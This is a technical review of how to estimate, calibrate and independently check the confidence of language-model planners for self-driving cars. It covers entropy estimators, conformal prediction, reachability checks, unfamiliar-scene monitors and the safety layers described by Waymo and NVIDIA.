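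*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. It compared the plug-in entropy of ten answers with a reference value computed from 100 answers and the models' own probabilities. The plug-in entropy was too low on average. A modified Chao–Shen estimator had a smaller error for every model on all four question sets, but the error could still be large. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the root-mean-square error fell from about 1.4 to 0.85. The error should be smaller when a model chooses from eight labels, because the free-text answers in this study had many possible meanings.

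McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that those with little bias often vary more from sample to sample. Their own small-sample method did well on 72 artificial distributions, with ten draws from each. But a variant of it came only third in overall AUROC among the methods they tested for detecting wrong language-model answers, so a better entropy estimate does not automatically give the best ranking. In earlier experiments by McCabe and colleagues, two scores that only estimate how many different meanings the model might produce beat all but one of the other methods that need no access to the model's internals. For a filter, I expect a count of the distinct labels to do nearly as well as a corrected entropy. C-TRAIL uses the score's size as well as the ranking, so bias matters more there.

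### Choosing the number, the penalty and the temperature

Cui and colleagues use five queries and a penalty weight of 0.3, but do not report testing either choice. Their sensitivity tests vary the smoothing rate, the traffic density and the number of lanes.

The threshold has to be set again if the number of queries is raised. With more votes, the entropy estimate rises towards its true value, so the same weight subtracts more. The 80–20 vehicle's average trust then falls from 0.70 towards 0.65, although the model has not changed. The pass rate of a filter that requires unanimity falls even faster. If the model gives a label 95% of the time, five votes all agree on it in 77% of cases, but twenty do so in only 36%.

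One batch of answers would be enough to test these choices. The software could query the model twenty times about each simulated scene, then compute the score from the first five, the first ten and all twenty answers, using several penalty weights for each. It could then compare how well each version of the score ranks right labels above wrong ones.

Temperature matters at least as much. If a model gives three possible one-token answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, five sampled answers will all agree 8% of the time. That rises to 16% at C-TRAIL's temperature of 0.7 and 62% at 0.3, although the most likely answer stays the same. McCabe and colleagues sample at 1.0 to measure uncertainty and take the answer itself from a separate query at 0.1. C-TRAIL uses the same five answers for both purposes, so one temperature has to suit both.

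### Eighteen seconds per decision

On the highway, C-TRAIL takes 18.0 seconds per step: 13.4 for the language-model stage, 3.8 for the tree search and 0.8 for updating trust. This is longer than its stated planning cycle of 5 to 10 seconds. At 24 metres per second, the speed in the sample prompt, the car travels about 430 metres in 18 seconds. Without the language-model stage, a step would take 4.6 seconds, which just fits the shortest cycle.

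| System | Time per decision or update | Distance at 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| C-TRAIL | 18.0 s | 433 m |
| GPT-Driver | 16.7 s | 402 m |
| DiLu | 15.4 s | 370 m |
| LanguageMPC | 12.4 s | 297 m |
| LMTraj (a fine-tuned path predictor) | 1.6 s | 37 m |
| UNCAP | about 1.5 s | 36 m |
| Distilled voting model of 2026 | 0.07–0.19 s | 2–5 m |
| DriveMind, one update of four hypotheses | 0.12 s | 3 m |

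Cui and colleagues measured the first five rows themselves. The other rows come from each system's own paper and were measured on different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

The C-TRAIL paper does not specify whether its five queries run in sequence or in parallel, so it is unclear how much time more queries would add. If the five run in sequence and take 13.4 seconds, each takes about 2.7 seconds, and twenty would take about 54 seconds. If they run in parallel, twenty would take little longer than five but cost four times as much.

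### Ways round the delay

C-TRAIL's proposed deployment sends its queries asynchronously, so the car keeps driving while it waits. This lets the planner work more often, but even if the software started a new request every five seconds and kept three running at once, each answer would still describe the traffic 13 seconds earlier. The trust score would describe agreement about that earlier scene, because the vote formula doesn't lower the score as the answer ages.

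Caching, which Cui and colleagues also suggest, stores answers and reuses them in similar scenes. A reused score measures agreement about the earlier scene, so its usefulness depends on how the software defines "similar". Caching also preserves scores that are high by chance. In the 80–20 example, a third of the stored entries would be unanimous and would keep a score of 1.00 each time the planner retrieved them. But filling the cache has no real-time deadline, so the software could send 59 queries per scene instead of five, and people could check the answers.

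DriveMind avoids the wait by running a small model in the vehicle's own loop. Its reasoner updates the scene hypotheses about twice a second, and a controller running ten times a second reuses the latest weights in between. The weights are at most about 0.6 seconds old, during which the vehicle travels up to 15 metres. On a workstation graphics card, Shi and colleagues measured 74 milliseconds per update with two hypotheses, 120 with four and 166 with six, so each extra hypothesis adds about 23 milliseconds. When the controller waited for an update at every step, each step took 177 milliseconds, which is too slow for ten steps a second. Updating every second step reduced the average to 95 milliseconds, and updating every sixth step reduced it to 57. The trade-off is that the score is a relative weight that builds up over time rather than a fresh vote.

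The distilled model by Yao and colleagues is fast because it predicts how a larger model's ten votes would split instead of collecting them. It takes about 0.07 seconds without example scenes in its prompt and 0.19 seconds with three, and its score is up to date. In familiar traffic, the prediction could even be better than a real set of ten votes, because training on about 10,200 scenes can average out some of the luck in any single set. The average gap between predicted and actual vote probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.18. For comparison, predicting an even split when the larger model's votes gave 0.8 and 0.2 would produce a gap of 0.19. In an unfamiliar scene, the small model may also predict a clear majority where the larger model's votes would have been divided.

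UNCAP sends a query only when the vehicle's intentions change. Bhatt and colleagues report that the planning query itself takes 1.33 seconds, and their confidence score needs no repeated sampling.

### From a raw score to a measured accuracy

An engineer can use labelled cases to turn any of these scores into a probability. With five votes, the software groups many past judgements by how their votes split, and the engineer measures how often the most common label in each group was right. The planner then looks up that accuracy instead of using the raw score.

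For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. Fixing 95% to within one point therefore takes

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}825$$

cases. Lower accuracies take more. The accuracies below are invented.

| Vote split | Raw trust | Measured accuracy | Cases for ±1 point | Cases for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
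| 5 | 1.00 | 95% | 1,800 | 73 |
| 4–1 | 0.65 | 80% | 6,100 | 246 |
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 60% | 9,200 | 369 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.31 | 65% | 8,700 | 350 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.08 | 45% | 9,500 | 380 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.00 | 40% | 9,200 | 369 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | −0.28 | 20% | 6,100 | 246 |

The table can correct the order of the scores as well as their size. Here, 3–1–1 is more reliable than 3–2, although the formula ranks 3–2 higher. More queries also mean more rows to fill, unless the engineer merges the rare splits. Ten votes among eight labels, for example, can split in 40 ways.

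Labels take almost no effort to produce in a simulator, and C-TRAIL's 100,000 steps per scenario should be plenty for the common splits. But the cases are not independent. Ten steps with ten neighbouring vehicles give 100 labels from one short run, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, those labels are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. The 1,800 cases for the first row would then take about 200 runs. Recommended actions take more work to label, since people have to decide which ones were acceptable.

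A safety engineer may care more about an upper limit on the error rate than about the exact accuracy. The calculation for identical answers applies again, with checked cases in place of votes. If the engineer checks 59 unanimous judgements and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that such judgements are right more than 95% of the time. At the same confidence level, showing that they are right more than 99% of the time takes 299 cases without a mistake, and 99.9% takes nearly 3,000.

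C-TRAIL's combined score also depends on measured motion, so it is continuous and doesn't fit a seven-row table. An engineer could divide the scores into bands or use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from score to accuracy. The curve has only two parameters, so it needs far fewer labelled cases than a detailed table, provided the true relationship is roughly S-shaped.

### Conformal prediction

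Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to produce sets of labels, rather than a probability for one label. The sets contain the right label at a rate the user chooses, say 90%, and they become larger when the model is less reliable.

The method first needs an error score for each labelled case. A common choice, which *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses in its account of the method for classifiers, is one minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct label. With five votes, that can be one minus the correct label's share. Suppose 19 labelled cases give these scores:

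| Votes for the correct label | Error score | Cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 18 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 19 |

The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score among the $n$ labelled cases, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the same threshold as the $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$ quantile. With 19 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.6.

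For a new vehicle, the software keeps every label with at least two of the five votes, because its error score would be 0.6 or less. A 4–1 split gives a set with one label. A 3–2 split between "ahead" and "right-ahead" gives a set with both, and the planner should choose a manoeuvre that is safe in either case. Five different answers give an empty set, which the planner can treat as no usable judgement.

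The set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets. (The literature calls this probability coverage, a word also used for the share of judgements that a filter keeps.) If two of the 19 cases had no vote for the correct label, the threshold would be 1.0 and every set would contain all eight labels. On the highway, 31.6% of C-TRAIL's unfiltered relations were wrong. If a third of those errors had no correct vote among the five, a valid 90% set would normally have to include every label. Conformal prediction cannot correct systematic errors, but if the labelled cases contain them, the sets become uninformative, whereas an agreement score stays high.

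The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. If there are no ties, the true rate after calibration typically differs from 90% by six or seven points with 19 labelled cases, and by about one point with 1,000. The guarantee is also an average over scenes, so a system could meet the 90% target by being right in 99% of routine scenes and 50% of difficult ones, if no more than 18% of scenes were difficult.

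### Consecutive frames and new cities

All this depends on exchangeability. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines data as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. In practice, the new case must look like another draw from the same pool as the labelled cases. This condition is weaker than independence, but it is still hard to meet with driving data.

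The first difficulty is that consecutive frames are not independent. A thousand frames from ten drives contain many near-copies of the same few situations, and a frame from an eleventh drive isn't interchangeable with them. The threshold may therefore rest on only ten independent cases. Taking one frame from each of many drives would help, as would treating a whole drive as a single case.

A new city changes the pool of cases, because roundabouts may be more common, the traffic denser or the lane markings different. C-TRAIL's unfiltered relation accuracy was 68.4% on the highway and 58.7% at the intersection, so a threshold calibrated on the highway would probably accept more wrong judgements at the intersection than intended. Changing the language model, prompt or temperature has a similar effect. So does planning with the filtered judgements, because the car may then drive differently from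 the one that collected the labelled cases and meet different traffic.

### Conformal methods in robot planning and driving

Ren and colleagues brought conformal prediction to language-model robot planners in 2023 with KnowNo, which produces a set of possible actions. The robot acts if the set contains one action and asks a person for help if it contains several. A car closing on another vehicle cannot wait for a passenger to answer, so a driving system must handle several possible actions another way, such as by simulating each one or slowing down.

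*CoFineLLM* (2025), which follows KnowNo's calibration procedure, treats a complete mission as one labelled case and uses the worst error at any step as its error score. Steps within a mission can therefore depend on one another, since only whole missions have to be exchangeable. The method is also demanding, because if each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a serious error, about 40% of missions would contain one, and the threshold would have to allow for them.

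*SafePath* (2025) uses conformal prediction to select safe paths for vehicles that plan with language models. The guarantee requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the calibration set. The general form of conformal prediction also assumes one true outcome per case. A road scene often allows several safe paths, so the labels have to record what counts as safe.

UNCAP applies the method to its object detector's confidence but reverses the usual order. Normally, the error rate is fixed first and the set of classes can be any size. Bhatt and colleagues want a set with exactly one class, so for each image they place the threshold at the second-highest confidence and derive the error rate from it. The standard guarantee applies to an error rate chosen in advance, so it does not cover one that depends on the image.

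The printed formula for UNCAP's perception uncertainty also appears to be inverted. Suppose the detector gives "car" a confidence of 0.90 and the next class 0.06, and 97% of the calibration error scores lie below 0.94. The matching error rate is 3%, but the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.97, so the clearest detections would get the highest uncertainty. The published experiments show confidence rising when vehicles share observations, so the program probably uses the intended version.

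## What can catch an error on which every answer agrees?

A check can catch an error that a model repeats in every answer if the check relies on something other than that model. Measured positions show where the other vehicles are, and reachability analysis can show that an action risks a crash, however often the model recommends it. Second models and monitors that detect unfamiliar scenes are weaker checks. Waymo and NVIDIA both describe safety systems that can overrule their driving models, but neither says how many errors those systems catch. None of these checks reliably interprets a police officer's gesture, so the planner still needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be right on such questions.

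### Reading relations off positions

Two subtractions are enough to assign any of C-TRAIL's eight relation labels. In the sample prompt by Cui and colleagues, the ego vehicle is at (408.13, 0.00) and vehicle 992 is at (422.72, 4.00). Vehicle 992 is therefore ahead by

$$\Delta s=422.72-408.13=14.59\text{ m}$$

and to the right by $\Delta d=4.00$ metres. With lanes 4 metres wide and cars about 5 metres long, a simple rule covers every case:

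| | More than 2 m to the left | Within 2 m sideways | More than 2 m to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 m ahead | LeftAhead | Ahead | RightAhead |
| Within 5 m lengthways | Left | (collision) | Right |
| More than 5 m behind | LeftBack | Back | RightBack |

Vehicle 712, at (442.23, 0.00), is 34.10 metres ahead in the same lane, so it is Ahead. Vehicle 992 is RightAhead. Five identical answers of "LeftAhead" for vehicle 992 would get full commonsense trust, but comparing them with the table would expose the mistake.

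Once the software has computed the label, there is little reason to ask the model for it. For example, the system in *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) takes left and right from the road map and writes them into the prompt, and the model only has to recommend actions. The system also measures positions along the centre line of the lane, so the same subtractions work on a bend.

The calculation depends on the sensors, so it has no coordinates for a car they miss. A programmer can also get the sign of $\Delta d$ wrong, which would reverse every label, but one test with a car in a known position would reveal the mistake.

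Other quantities need an assumption about what people will do. The gap to vehicle 712 would close in about six seconds if both cars held their current acceleration, but in about 29 seconds if both held their speed. The coordinates don't show which the other driver intends. Subtracting coordinates gives the distance to a police officer directing traffic, but not whether the officer's gesture means stop or go.

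### Checking whether the action can end safely

*VLM-CASE* reviews designs in which a vision-language model influences the plan, the controller's settings, the training reward or the action itself. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), none of them has a safety guarantee built into its structure. SanDRA aims to provide one through reachability analysis, which works out every state the car could reach while carrying out an action:

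1. The language model ranks three recommendations, each combining a speed action with a lane action, such as "decelerate, follow lane". The software offers it only lane changes that the road layout allows.
2. The software translates each recommendation into a logical formula. "Accelerate" means that acceleration stays above 0.2 metres per second squared at every step. "Left lane" means that the car eventually enters the left lane and stays there.
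3. It predicts where the other vehicles could be at each future step.
4. Starting from the car's present state, it computes all the positions and speeds the car could have one step later, within its limits on acceleration. It deletes those that overlap another vehicle or break the formula, then repeats the calculation from what is left.
5. If nothing is left before the end of the period, the car can't carry out the action without risking a collision, and the software moves on to the next recommendation. If all three fail, the car brakes on a fail-safe path that the software has prepared in parallel.

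Suppose the model recommends "faster" behind vehicle 712. SanDRA's cautious prediction allows for other vehicles braking or accelerating at up to 12 metres per second squared, so in the worst case vehicle 712 stops in 1.9 seconds. If the cars are 5 metres long, the gap between them is 29.1 metres. Even the gentlest acceleration that counts as "faster" closes that gap in 2.1 seconds, so the set of reachable states becomes empty and the software rejects the action, even if all five of the model's answers recommend it.

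The result depends on the length of the prediction. In SanDRA's highway tests, the cautious prediction covered only 1.6 seconds, so by this simplified calculation "faster" would pass, and the fail-safe path would have to deal with what followed. A "verified" action also isn't strictly proven to have a safe path. The exact set of reachable states is too hard to compute, so the software uses a slightly larger set that contains it. If this larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but if it isn't, the exact set could still be empty. The long-term guarantee therefore depends on the fail-safe path.

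The formula can include traffic law as well. German law requires enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, which SanDRA expresses as

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}+v\,t_d$$

where $b$ and $b_{\text{lead}}$ are the strongest braking of each car and $t_d$ is the reaction time. With SanDRA's values of 6 metres per second squared for the ego vehicle and 0.4 seconds, and 12 for vehicle 712, the required distance is 36.0 metres. The car in C-TRAIL's prompt is already about 7 metres too close.

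In one published case, GPT-4o was instructed to drive faster as the car approached a junction. Its top recommendation was to accelerate into the right lane, which failed the check 2.4 seconds ahead because of the car in front. Its next choice, changing lane at constant speed, also failed. Slowing down in the current lane passed until Lin and colleagues added three traffic rules. One required a safe distance and another forbade abrupt braking. The car was going too fast to obey both, so it braked to a standstill on the fail-safe path.

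### What SanDRA's tests found

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu in Highway-env, the simulator used for C-TRAIL. In each setting, they ran ten traffic situations three times, for six seconds each time, with GPT-4o recommending SanDRA's actions. They counted a run as successful if it finished without a collision.

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Steps with fail-safe braking |
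|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | – |
| SanDRA, most likely movements of other cars | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all permitted movements | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4–8% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 26–27% |

How a system predicts other cars' movements matters at least as much as the check. When SanDRA considered only the most likely movement of each car, it crashed in five of the 30 runs in lighter traffic. When it considered every permitted movement, it never crashed. DiLu crashed in two runs. The comparison between versions of SanDRA is fairer than the one with DiLu, because Lin and colleagues strengthened the simulator's braking for SanDRA's emergencies and DiLu apparently had no such option.

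In lighter traffic, the version that considered all permitted movements covered 113.6 metres, slightly less than DiLu's 116.5. Adding the rules reduced this to 85.6 metres. Lin and colleagues explain that the simulator usually starts the cars too close together, so the system first has to brake to open a legal gap. The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o's answer.

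The guarantee covers vehicles that the sensors have detected and that move within the assumed limits. It doesn't cover the meaning of a scene, so a collision-free path past a police officer may pass the check even though the officer has signalled the car to stop. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls verifying meaning a major hurdle, because someone has to turn vague rules in ordinary language into exact logic.

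### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor ignores the answer and tests whether the scene resembles those the system has learned from. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, presented one for motion planners at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A learned planner first encodes each scene as a list of numbers, $z$. The monitor then estimates how common such an encoding is among familiar scenes:

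$$\log p(z)=\log p_0(z_0)-\int_0^1 \nabla\cdot u_t(z_t)\,dt$$

Here $u_t$ is a velocity field learned by a neural network. It gradually moves points from a simple distribution $p_0$ (a mixture of bell curves) to the distribution of familiar scenes. The software runs this movement backwards from $z$ to its starting point $z_0$, looks up the density there, and corrects for how much the movement spread nearby points apart or squeezed them together. If the result is low, the software marks the scene as unfamiliar.

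Wang and colleagues tested the monitor with four learned planners on nuPlan, which sorts recorded traffic into 73 scene types. They treated the more common half, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. The monitor's average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85 across three ways of running the simulator, compared with about 0.76 for the best earlier method in each.

If a car's monitor uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes, between 55% and 61% of unfamiliar scenes also pass. Out of 10,000 scenes with nuPlan's proportions, 500 are unfamiliar. If about 61% of those pass, the monitor flags about 193 unfamiliar scenes and 475 familiar ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms are false.

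Part of the score depends on the planner. Wang and colleagues add to it the planner's confidence in its candidate paths, which raises the AUROC by one to five points. A planner that is confidently wrong would therefore make the scene look more familiar.

REDOUBT also predicts from the planned path whether the car will cause a collision, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76. Together, the two parts find 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases, but Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the car drives through it without trouble, and they give no false-alarm rate for the combined system. Familiar scenes with driving violations contribute only 1.2 of the 90.5 percentage points.

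These tests involved no language model. Applying the method to one would require a separate scene encoder, because companies that rent out models usually don't provide their internal encodings or training data. Engineers could then define "familiar" as similar to the scenes on which they had tested the model. Even so, the monitor would miss many systematic errors, because they also occur in familiar scenes. For example, three cars on a straight motorway are a very familiar scene, but a model with the wrong sign convention misplaces two of them every time.

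### Asking a second model

A second language model helps only if its mistakes have different causes from the first model's, and models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. Adding one to a filter can therefore have a large or negligible effect. In the earlier invented example, 820 unanimous judgements passed the filter and 720 of them (88%) were right. Suppose the software now keeps only those that a second model confirms, and that this model rejects 72 of the right answers as well as any errors it catches.

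| Of the 100 wrong answers, the second model repeats | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Accuracy of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 648 | 30 | 96% |
| 80 | 648 | 80 | 89% |

In the bottom row, the system loses a tenth of its right answers and gains about one percentage point.

Giving the second model different information should help more than choosing one from a different company. For example, a model that receives the camera image instead of coordinates can't misread the coordinates, although glare or an obstructed view could cause other errors.

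Lin and colleagues list DiLu among the systems that leave the safety check to another language model, but DiLu's reviewing model works after the drive, when it can no longer prevent a crash. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgements that grades a driving model's written reasoning. NVIDIA uses the grades to select training examples and as rewards in further training. This may well improve the driving model, but errors that AlpaJudge doesn't recognise will survive the training, so it would be a poor choice for catching them on the road. According to the 2025 review of motion planning, any checker that interprets a scene can also misread it or hallucinate.

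### Falling back on a conventional planner

A vehicle can also run a conventional planner beside the learned one and switch to it when necessary. Whether this helps with an error that every answer repeats depends on what triggers the switch.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reports that the model runs in parallel with a more traditional, rules-based system. Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. He didn't explain how the evaluator measures confidence. If it relied on the model's own output, a consistent misreading would look like high confidence, and the evaluator would not switch to the simpler system.

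A separate system with its own view of the road could still catch such an error. NVIDIA says that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines an end-to-end AI system, which does the main driving, with a parallel classical safety system. It says elsewhere that this provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The software is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it and is a further check. NVIDIA does not report in either statement how often the classical system takes over or how often it is right to do so.

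Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a safety layer, a separate AI-based system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. A dangerous path should therefore get the same check whether the mistake behind it was made with high or low confidence.

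It is unclear how separate the validation layer is from the model that generates paths. Waymo says in its 2025 account that the decoder that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If the validation layer relies on those signals, a mistake in the shared part of the model could affect both the path and the check. Waymo also reports more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that result is for the whole service, so we can't tell from it how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

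In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that high safety standards also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. With this claim, Waymo did not publish a comparison of its system with and without the layer.

A fallback also has to handle the scene that caused the problem. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire, the lanes past it may be clear. A conventional planner that considers only free space could send the car straight past the flames, and a validation layer that checks only for collisions could approve the path. Waymo uses its vision-language model in this case to prompt the car to take a different route or turn back.

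### What safety standards require

Two international standards apply to this kind of failure. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by a system's design or performance being inadequate for the situation, rather than by a fault. One example is a computer that is working properly but gives the same wrong label five times. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including safety requirements, data, designs that limit the effects of failures, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument.

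Both standards describe a process and leave developers to set and justify their own targets. ISO's published summaries of their scope mention no minimum calibration or threshold for a confidence score. A developer who based a safety argument on such a score would still need evidence that the score is reliable, such as the measured error rate among high-scoring judgements and a reason to expect the same rate on the road.

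### What the checks leave to the score

An action can pass every safety check and still be a poor choice. Lin and colleagues tested this on 800 recorded urban scenes by comparing the language models' first recommendation with what the human driver did.

| What the driver did | First recommendation was safe | First recommendation matched the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Kept speed | 90.8% | 51.8% |
| Accelerated | 85.5% | 11.0% |
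| Slowed down | 92.0% | 25.0% |

Many of the mismatches were probably acceptable alternatives. But when several actions are safe, the reachability check can't assess which is best, so SanDRA takes the one that the model ranked highest. The software could check all 12 combinations of actions in less time than the model takes to answer, so it needs the model only to choose among the safe ones.

A trust score can help with that choice, but the threshold should vary with the judgement. If three of five answers report a fire ahead and the software has verified that turning off the road is safe, acting on this weak agreement is sensible because a false warning would delay the car by only a few minutes. An answer that a police officer is waving the car through needs much stronger support.

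The score also needs to be calibrated separately on the judgements that no other check covers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 unanimous judgements. Of these, 800 are about positions, and 80 of those are wrong. The other 200 are about meaning, such as gestures and intentions, and 40 of those are wrong. Replacing the position labels with correct computed ones raises overall accuracy from 88% to 96%, but the judgements about meaning are still 80% accurate. An engineer who then calibrated the score on all 1,000 would estimate a 4% error rate for a unanimous reading of the officer's gesture, when the rate for judgements about meaning is 20%.
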